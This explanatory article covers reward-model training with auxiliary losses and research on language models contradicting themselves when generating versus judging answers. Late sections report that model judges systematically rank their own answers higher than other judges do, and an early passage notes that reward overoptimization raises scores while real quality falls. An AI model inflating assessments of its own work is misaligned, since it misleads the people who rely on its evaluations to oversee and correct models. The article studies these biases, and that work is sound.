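# Auxiliary losses for reward models and the inconsistency between what language models generate and what they judge correct

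## How reward models are trained, and two ways to ask a model about an answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number scoring the answer's quality. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores to train their language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Most reward models are converted language models, and developers usually train them with a single objective, or loss, which is to score the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. Some researchers add a second objective, called an auxiliary loss, and often find that the scores become more accurate, especially on data unlike the training data. Other researchers have found that language models often reject answers they produced. Since an auxiliary loss can train one network to both write and judge answers, it has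 also been suggested as a possible remedy for that inconsistency. Whether it reduces the inconsistency and whether it improves the scores are separate questions that need separate evidence.

### From language model to reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the human judge because people cannot rate answers at the volume this last step needs, and nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. The reward model can also be used without further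 training in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, optimizing past some point keeps raising the score while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

A language model has two parts, in the description that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give. The larger part, the backbone, turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The smaller part, the unembedding matrix, turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step converts these into probabilities for the next token. To get a reward model, engineers attach a different output layer, the reward head. In its standard form the head is a list of weights u, as long as the hidden state h, and the score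 of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩,

which means: multiply each entry of the hidden state by its weight and add up the results. The hidden state normally comes from the last token, the first point at which the network has processed the whole answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that a special end marker in that position improved their models, perhaps because without one the network had to produce a score with no sign of whether the text was over.

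Reward model designs differ in whether they keep the language model's next-token output layer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), replaced this layer with a single scalar output, which left a network that can score text but can't write it. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) does the same, using one linear layer. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) kept the next-token layer and added a reward head that works from the same hidden states.

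In either design, training normally changes the backbone as well as the head. When Yang and colleagues froze the backbone of a two-billion-parameter model and trained only a new head, it ranked 63.8% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole network. The pretrained hidden states are evidently not good enough for ranking, but the updates that improve them can also damage what the backbone learned in pretraining.

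### The preference loss

Training data come as comparisons. The InstructGPT team showed labelers between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To turn pairs into a loss, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

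P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choosing the network's weights so that the labelers' actual choices come out as probable as possible then amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the preference loss

L_pref = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model assigns the labeler's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17.

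| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 101.2 | 100.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Each pair pushes on the scores with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. If the model scores a pair in the wrong order by 0.8, the push is 0.69, more than twice what it would be if the order were right by the same amount. A pair in the right order by a wide margin has almost no effect.

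This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. After training, the InstructGPT team added a constant to the scores so that answers written by labelers averaged zero, and then used the scores for reinforcement learning.

A preference pair also doesn't record why the labeler preferred one answer. The labeler may have picked it because it was correct, polite or longer, and the pair would look the same in each case. A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Askell and colleagues suspected that training on preferences alone tends to pick up "trivial" features such as length and token frequency.

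The formula also has no term for the abilities the network already had. Pretraining taught the backbone grammar, facts and some arithmetic, and the formula doesn't penalize an update that erases part of this as long as the training pairs stay in the right order.

When answers are either right or wrong, as in school mathematics, developers can train the reward model, usually called a verifier, directly on that label. Its correctness loss is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one, where p = σ(r) is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. The level of the score matters here, since a score of zero means a predicted probability of one half. But the label still doesn't include why an answer is right or wrong, and the loss still doesn't reward the network's other abilities.

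### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Researchers compare reward models by testing them on held-out pairs, which are comparisons not used in training. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of these pairs in which the chosen answer scores strictly higher, with a tie counting as one half. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. For verifiers, where each answer is labeled individually, a similar measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one.

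Reward models can't be expected to predict human preferences with 100% accuracy, because people disagree. The InstructGPT team split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labelers in the training set and 69.6% on those of the others. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's preferences about as well as another labeler would have. A scorer could do better by always choosing the answer that most labelers prefer. It would match individual labelers between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Still, the room for improvement on familiar data is small, and testing a method on out-of-distribution data, with other kinds of prompts and answers, can be more informative.

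### Adding a second loss

A combined objective has the form

L = L_pref + λ · L_aux,

where the weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Askell and colleagues, who used an early version, gave both terms a weight of one. Yang and colleagues write (1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_aux, which has the same minimum as the first form with λ = α / (1 − α).

When the auxiliary loss has its own output layer, it updates that layer and the backbone, while the preference loss updates the reward head and the same backbone. The auxiliary loss can therefore affect the score only by changing the hidden states that the reward head takes as input. Developers can discard the extra layer after training, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than it would without the auxiliary loss.

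Auxiliary losses fall into three families, the oldest of which is text prediction. It adds the pretraining objective, the language-modelling loss, to reward training. This loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text, each given the tokens before it, and researchers usually compute it on the preferred answer. Lambert traces the practice to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier in that paper learned to predict text and label solutions at once, but according to Lambert the practice "did not continue as the default".

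Labelers who evaluated InstructGPT also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction or made something up. Another auxiliary loss can train the network to predict such labels alongside the preference. Developers can also constrain the scores, for instance by penalizing scores far from zero, or build the constraint into the preference loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference, using a larger margin when the labelers' preference was stronger. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. The pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4 would then have a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, and the loss would stay high until the score difference exceeded 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

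The remaining family trains the network to write judgements. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) does this with a model that scores images against an instruction. One head outputs the score, while a language head learns to reproduce critiques that GPT-5 wrote for 200,000 samples. The weight α that controls the language loss is 0.7. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training from yes-or-no feedback, estimates that reward models that reason step by step before each verdict are about a hundred times slower than models that output a score directly. Using critiques only during training avoids this slowdown, which is much of the approach's appeal.

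### Generator and validator

A language model can judge an answer without a reward head if the prompt asks it to. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT answered 15 when asked "what is 7+8?" but answered "False" when given "7+8=15, True or False?". The paper calls the model a generator when the prompt asks for an answer, and a validator when the prompt contains an answer and asks whether it is correct. The model has the same weights in both roles, and generator-validator consistency is agreement between its outputs in the two.

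The two ways of asking can disagree in either direction. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model answered yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". It answered no when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of".

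The poodle example depends on probabilities, since the model never denied anything outright. Researchers therefore often replace the yes-or-no verdict with the validator log-odds, log(P(yes) / P(no)). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the log-odds are log 4, or 1.39; at even odds they are zero. *RLBFF* uses these log-odds as its reward, so its reward model is literally a validator. A network with a separate reward head is a validator only in a looser sense, because it scores answers through a layer that it doesn't use when it writes or replies yes or no. Its score may differ from the verdict the same network would give in words, so measuring the reward head's accuracy does not show whether the model's verdicts are consistent with the answers it generates.

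### Inconsistency and unequal ability

Papers in this field use the word "gap" for two different things. One is inconsistency, where a model produces an answer and then rejects it, or endorses an answer that it would hardly ever produce. The other is unequal ability, where a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, or the reverse. There is good reason to expect unequal ability. Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *RankAlign* that a generator has to select one answer from an enormous number, whereas a validator selects from a handful of options, often just yes and no.

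A model that is equally accurate at answering questions and judging its own answers can contradict itself often or never. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the correct verdict on 80 of its 100 answers. If the 20 wrong verdicts fall on the 20 wrong answers, the model endorses every answer and never contradicts itself. If they fall on 20 of the right answers, it rejects those 20 and also, correctly, the 20 wrong ones, which makes 40 contradictions. If the same generator had a perfect validator, ability would be unequal, but there would be only 20 contradictions, and each would expose a real mistake. Removing contradictions is therefore not an improvement in itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that, among ten frontier models, the more consistent ones reproduced more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed.

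Razin and colleagues produced an extreme case of unequal ability on purpose. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a graph that visits every point exactly once; checking a proposed route is easy, while finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. In one version the model had no reward head at all. Its score for an answer was

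β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model),

where β is a fixed constant. This version ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly. When the researchers had it write routes, it did not produce a single valid one.

The ratio in the formula explains how that is possible. A valid route gets a high score by becoming more probable than it was, even if it remains extremely improbable. Razin and colleagues prove that valid answers can outscore all invalid ones by a margin δ even if their total probability grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ/β = 5 the factor is 148, so valid routes that started with a combined probability of one in a trillion could end at about one in seven billion. The model could then rank valid routes above invalid ones but almost never generate a valid one, even though the scores are computed from its own generation probabilities.

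An auxiliary loss that trains a reward model to write good answers as well as score them, from the same hidden states, may keep the two roles in agreement, because what the model learns about an answer in one role is available in the other. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, start from the related intuition that more consistency will bring more accuracy. They train one model on a weighted sum of generator and validator losses, and add a separate term that pulls the two rankings together rather than relying on the shared network alone. This is reasonable, since an ordinary language model already uses the same weights for both roles and still contradicts itself. The benefit of joint training is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires comparing how often two reward models reject their own answers when both keep their next-token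 layer and differ only in the auxiliary loss.

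## Observations: how often models reject their own answers

A simple way to count contradictions is to ask a model a question and then ask it whether its answer is correct. But a model that always answered yes to the second question would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, presented at ICLR 2024, avoids this problem in two ways.

### Removing the advantage of always saying yes

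One solution is to randomly ask the model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, then have it judge that answer under a separate prompt that doesn't say which was requested. Its two roles agree if it accepts an answer it wrote to be correct or rejects one it wrote to be incorrect. A model that accepts every answer now scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

The other solution is to make the validator choose between two options. Suppose a model has rewritten a sentence to make it funnier. The validator prompt shows the original and the rewrite in random order, labeled A and B, and asks which is funnier. A model that always picked A would again score 50%.

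Li and colleagues used the random request for three tasks. In arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to five digits. In planning arithmetic, it must change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new result, such as 52. For harmful questions, it writes either an innocuous or a harmful reply, then judges whether the reply is harmful. Three more tasks use the choice between A and B. For trivia questions, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, then picks the correct one. In style transfer, it rewrites a text in a given style. In prompt prioritization, it receives a persona and a task that conflicts with the persona's beliefs, and must write a response that fits the persona.

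| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 89.6% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style transfer | 92.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Arithmetic | 67.7% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Prompt prioritization | 79.6% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Planning arithmetic | 66.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6% |
| Average | 79.1% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

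These results date from June 2023. The averages for OpenAI's three models cover only five tasks, because they gave the same stock reply to harmful questions whatever the prompt asked for. Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 61.5% on the same five tasks, and it did about as well as guessing on four of the full six. GPT-4 scored about 95% on trivia and style transfer but only 52% on prompt prioritization, where the weaker GPT-3.5 reached 79.6%. Consistency was often higher on tasks that the models were good at.

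The validator can be right even when a pair counts as a contradiction in these tests. In one example, Alpaca-30B had to change the equation above and proposed 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which equals 61. When asked whether it equals 52, the model correctly said no. This pair would count as a contradiction, caused entirely by the generator, if the prompt had asked for a correct change, but as agreement if it had asked for an incorrect one. Li and colleagues later trained Alpaca-30B on the pairs that agreed, but the figures in the table describe the models before any such training.

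### Twelve tests of newer models

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a contradiction in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. To measure such contradictions, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it in a separate query. Incoherence ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models, where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means consistency no better than chance. In a related benchmark, seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

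Mancoridis and Hitzig extended the approach in a paper for ICML 2026. They tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. Each model received questions from five benchmarks, two on general reasoning and three on medicine, finance and other professional work. The model named the concept that a question depended on, such as Bayes' rule, and then took up to twelve tests built on that concept or question. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 test results.

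The twelve tests fall into three groups. In two tests, the model edits a multiple-choice question and then answers the edited version. In four, it writes an answer with reasoning that is correct, flawed or incomplete, as the prompt requires, and then judges what it wrote. In the other six, which the paper calls ontological, it lists examples, non-examples or properties of a concept and then checks them.

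The "none of the above" test belongs to the first family. In the paper's example, the original question is "What is 3 + 5?", with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. As generator, the model is instructed to change the question just enough to make every option wrong, and to add "None of the above" as the new correct option. The question might become "What is 3 + 15?". The model then answers its own question in a fresh query, and the roles agree if it picks "None of the above".

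Someone guessing among five options would pick the new one a fifth of the time, whereas guessing on a yes-or-no test succeeds half the time. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale each agreement rate p using the rate p₀ expected from guessing:

adjusted score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

The adjusted score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "none of the above" 77% of the time, so its adjusted score is (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.71. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 (it picked the option only about 30% of the time). The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.21, so the order of the last three could easily be chance, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 probably isn't. The researchers dropped any multiple-choice question that a model originally got wrong. When a model didn't pick "none of the above", it may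 have left one of the old options correct when it edited the question, or it may have edited the question properly and then solved it wrongly.

The other ten tests end in a yes-or-no verdict, and "yes" always counts as consistent. In five of them "yes" means the model approves of what it wrote, and in the other five it means the model found a fault that it had been prompted to include.

| What the model has to write | Meaning of "yes" | Average adjusted score |
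|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | Approval | 0.66 |
| Valid example of a concept | Approval | 0.89 |
| Example with attributes that all hold | Approval | 0.78 |
| List of examples | Approval | 0.60 |
| List of properties | Approval | 0.77 |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | Fault found | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | Fault found | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | Fault found | −0.08 |
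| Invalid example of a concept | Fault found | 0.67 |
| Example with at least one false attribute | Fault found | 0.91 |

This design partly brings back the flaw that Li and colleagues removed. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on all ten tests, even after the adjustment for guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Leniency toward one's own work, however, would raise the scores in the top half of the table and lower those in the bottom half. Without the test on incomplete reasoning, both halves average 0.74, so the models as a group don't seem lenient.

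Individual models can still be strict or lenient. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write an example with attributes that all held, it approved the result only 39% of the time. When it had to include a false attribute, it reported a fault every time. A validator that finds fault with most lists would produce both figures, so the perfect score on false attributes may reflect strict judging rather than consistency.

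To check repeatability, Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 tests five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of the runs gave a test's most common result, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the disagreement. However, the scores cover only a selected set of questions. The researchers excluded questions that a model answered incorrectly, questions for which it couldn't name a single concept, and tests in which it refused to write misleading reasoning. These exclusions differ from model to model and may remove the harder material.

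### Self-agreement and clinical mistakes

If a model that agrees with itself is more reliable, developers could use consistency to choose between models without knowing the right answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this idea on 215 physician-confirmed medical errors that AI models had made in conversations with patients. In one, a patient with ischemic heart disease reported chest tightness. The model should have put urgent safety instructions first, but it discussed anxiety at length and suggested emergency care if further symptoms appeared.

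The researchers chose 49 medical concepts, such as triage and hypoglycemia, and calculated what share of the errors under each concept a model reproduced. An error with three concept tags counted as a third of an error under each. They then estimated how this share depends on the model's average consistency on the twelve tests and on its accuracy on questions about the same concept in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The equation is

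log-odds of reproducing an error = β₀ + β₁ · (exam accuracy) + β₂ · (consistency).

Exam accuracy averaged 90%. Models with higher accuracy reproduced fewer errors, while those with higher consistency reproduced more. The estimated coefficient on consistency, β₂, is 1.116. If two models had equal exam accuracy but differed in consistency by 0.2 (about one standard deviation in this sample), the more consistent one would have 1.25 times the odds of reproducing an error. For example, if the less consistent model reproduced 30% of the errors, the other would reproduce about 35%.

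| Analysis | β₂ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the same concept may be related | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| Results for the same concept or the same model may be related | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| As above, without the test on incomplete reasoning | 0.617 | 0.521 | 0.236 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

The first row overstates the certainty. The sample has 440 combinations of a model and a concept, but those that share a model tend to be similar, and consistency varies mainly between models. The evidence is much weaker in the second row, which accounts for this. The last row shows that the association disappears within a single model. The concepts that a model applies most consistently aren't the ones on which it reproduces the most errors.

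The comparison covers very few models. The clinical analysis left out Gemini 3 Pro, whose endpoint was discontinued during the project, and the count of 440 combinations fits nine models rather than ten. A comparison of nine models can show that high self-agreement doesn't guarantee few clinical errors, but not that making a model more consistent would cause errors, because the models also differ in developer, training data and style, any of which could affect both self-agreement and clinical errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the analysis as observational.

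The test on incomplete reasoning suggests one such explanation. The model has to give a correct answer but leave out a necessary step of the reasoning, then judge whether the reasoning is incomplete. GPT-5 diagnosed a girl's knee pain and supported the diagnosis with her age, injury and symptoms. It then judged its reasoning complete, which counted as a contradiction. But GPT-5 may have failed to leave a gap. A model that tends to write thorough explanations would score badly on this test, and it might also omit fewer warnings when it talks to patients. That would produce the observed association without consistency causing any harm. This is speculative, but it would explain why β₂ falls by almost half when the test is removed.

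### Which role made the mistake

*LUMOS* (2026), a paper on how training data shape what models know, sorts a model's verdicts on its own answers into four outcomes, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the model accepts it. The accuracy of the verdicts is the share of all answers that are either correct and accepted or incorrect and rejected. A plain consistency rate counts every acceptance, whether or not the answer is correct. Telling these cases apart requires known answers, which Mancoridis and Hitzig deliberately did without so that their tests could run automatically on any question.

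Several studies used known answers or human ratings to measure judging as a separate ability. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Both the models and the people wrote answers and picked the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the correct one, and on 7 this was true of both models.

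The models' accuracy at picking the right answer depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the other summaries were about something else, and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate with both kinds. West and colleagues also asked the models questions about text the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

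West and colleagues compare models with people, which limits what their results show about self-contradiction. They count a dataset as support if a model writes at least as well as people but judges less well than they do. Such a model might still judge better than it writes. Also, a human wrote the correct option in the picking tests, so a model that rejected it wasn't rejecting its own answer.

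*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems. The researchers had a model write several answers to a question and then choose the best of them. The model's generating score was the average quality of a randomly picked answer, and its judging score was the average quality of the answers it chose. If a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, the judging score should be higher. The researchers tested 14 models, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. In 54 of 56 tests, the judging score was not significantly higher. On average, it was 0.76 percentage points lower in mathematics and 0.99 points lower in trivia.

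The result of 54 out of 56 is weaker evidence than it looks. Jiang and colleagues made "models are not better at judging" the null hypothesis, which stands unless the data clearly contradict it, so a small real advantage could go unnoticed. The strongest models also had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo scored 93.6% in mathematics when answers were picked at random and 94.3% when it chose them itself. A few smaller models did worse choosing answers themselves than with random picks. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% in trivia, which suggests that it favored wrong answers or couldn't handle the selection prompt.

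As in the tests by West and colleagues, easier wrong options helped. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the model chose far better than chance. A model's own mistakes are presumably among the hardest for it to detect, since whatever made it write them can also make them look right. The training objective may matter too. Two Flan models, whose pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, gained about 5 points on both trivia and truthfulness by choosing among their own answers. Their training data also differed from that of the other models, so Jiang and colleagues advise caution about the cause.

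In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy in judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy in answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, three OpenAI models of increasing ability. They tested the models on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, to find out how far they could trust models to screen answers to unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The strongest model, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers correctly 65% of the time.

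These two percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing almost never produces a correct answer to an open question but produces a correct verdict half the time. When most answers are wrong, a validator can be right more than half the time by rejecting everything. In a separate comparison of validators on 500 answers, Nie and colleagues' figures imply that only 65 answers were correct. The table gives the acceptance rates implied by these figures.

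| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 22% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 87% | 24% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Repeated checks by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 6% | 85% |
| Rejecting every answer | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Even the most elaborate validator had a lower share of correct verdicts than one that rejects everything, so this share is a poor measure of skill. It is more informative to compare how often a model accepts correct answers with how often it accepts wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted both almost equally often, while o3 clearly distinguished between them. More capable models therefore do judge better, although part of the rise in correct verdicts comes from rejecting more answers. Nie and colleagues also found that the model that answers better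 isn't always the better judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 gave better verdicts.

### The wording of the prompt

The generator and judge roles differ only in their prompts, so a contradiction may come from how one prompt is worded. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the same Alpaca-30B weights had a consistency on planning arithmetic of 50.2%, about chance, with the original prompts and 71.2% with prompts that made the model reason step by step.

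Validator prompts can have an equally large effect. When Nie and colleagues replaced their simple prompt with a more structured one that asked whether the answer was accurate and complete, o3's acceptance of correct answers fell from 78% to 50%. If those had been o3's own answers, the new wording alone would have created many contradictions. The repeated runs by Mancoridis and Hitzig can't reveal this effect because they used the same prompts every time.

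Some findings hold up when the prompts change. Jiang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 Chat models two or three times as many worked examples of how to choose, and in other runs added explanations to the examples. The benefit of choosing remained close to zero or negative. But all these prompts asked the model to compare several long answers and return the label of one, and that format may be the obstacle. Jennifer Hu and Michael C. Frank found in a 2024 paper, cited in the online overview *Generator-Validator Gap*, that the extra demands of a test can hide what smaller models can do. Asking for each verdict in several formats would help separate a model's judgement from its handling of the prompt. Recording the probability of "yes" would also help, since counting verdicts treats a "yes" at 51% the same as one at 99%.

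### Judges that favor their own answers

A model can also approve its own answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. Researchers have found that language models used as graders tend to prefer their own output, a bias called self-preference. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated its own accuracy much more than that of other models, OpenAI's models overestimated one another's accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overestimated the accuracy of all the models. The repeated checks with o3 removed most of this bias.

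Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers isn't enough to show bias. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that is much stronger than its competitor may prefer its own answer every time and be right every time. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved this problem by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that practicing physicians had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer the researchers calculated

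self-preference = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

A positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The models were among the most recent in mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In a second experiment, the models ranked simulated consultations with patients, and the average advantage was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on conversation length.

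Ansari and colleagues didn't compare these rankings with the verdicts of physicians, but the ranks alone show that the models placed their own answers about one place too high on average. The ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5, and a difference of 1.22 places implies that the models gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4 and the other answers about 4.7. Some models may have seen merits in their own answers that the other judges missed, but this can't justify the whole difference, because the eight answers can't all deserve a better rank than their average.

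The bias doesn't depend on telling the judge which answer is its own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the author of each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. It also persisted when they removed the grading criteria. Familiarity is a possible cause. *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 paper on panels of model judges, cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Text that a model has just written is usually probable under that model. If the model rates probable text more highly, it will approve of its mistakes along with its correct answers.

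## Theory: when answer probabilities should match verdicts

Counting contradictions covers only the answers that a model produced. Researchers can instead compare the generator's and the validator's probabilities for many candidate answers, including ones that the model would almost never write. To interpret the comparison, they need to know how the two probabilities would be related in a model that never contradicted itself.

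### Correlation over all candidate answers

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a simple rule: the answers that a model is more likely to generate should also be the ones it endorses more strongly. They compare the validator log-odds with the generator's log-odds,

log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the model's reply begins with the first token of the candidate answer. Their measure of consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two, taken over all questions and candidates together. On the paper's scale it is 100 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

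The researchers tested small open models on four tasks. In category naming, the model completes sentences such as "A poodle is a kind of". In word substitution, it replaces a word in a sentence without changing the meaning. The other two tasks are predicting the last word of a passage and answering trivia questions. All four tasks have data with correct candidates, but only the first two also include incorrect ones.

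| Task | Gemma-2-2B, all candidates | Gemma-2-2B, correct only | Llama-3.2-3B, all candidates | Llama-3.2-3B, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category naming | 76.4 | 54.8 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| Word substitution | 58.4 | 32.8 | 53.8 | 27.0 |
| Last word of a passage | – | 6.1 | – | 9.3 |
| Trivia | – | 19.4 | – | 13.0 |

The correlations over all candidates are higher partly because both roles can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This splits the points into two clusters, which creates a correlation even if the two scores are unrelated within each cluster. The columns for correct answers avoid this effect and allow a comparison of all four tasks.

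Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of only 6.1, even though it accepted 90.8% of the correct last words as a validator and had 99.3% of them among its 100 most likely tokens as a generator. When a model approves of nearly everything in both roles, there is little variation left to correlate. Conversely, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a model will accept what it writes. Llama-3.2-3B accepted only 5% of its own top answers in category naming, despite a correlation of 78.5. A validator that is heavily biased towards "no" can still put the answers in the right order, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

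The wording of the prompts matters here too. With three other pairs of prompts for category naming, Gemma-2-2B's correlation was 78.0, 68.4 and 53.6.

### Why a correct answer can be improbable

In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues explain why their earlier rule is too strict. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct terms for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both, but a good generator will produce "heart attack" far more often because people use that term more.

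Correct answers also compete for probability in a generator, whose probabilities must add up to 1, while a validator can give every correct answer a probability near 1. For example, a generator that split its probability evenly among the seven noble gases would give each 1/7, or log-odds of −1.8, while a confident validator might give each 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. It is also unclear whether an even split is ideal. Some researchers want models to spread their answers evenly, and others want them to match how often each answer appears in text.

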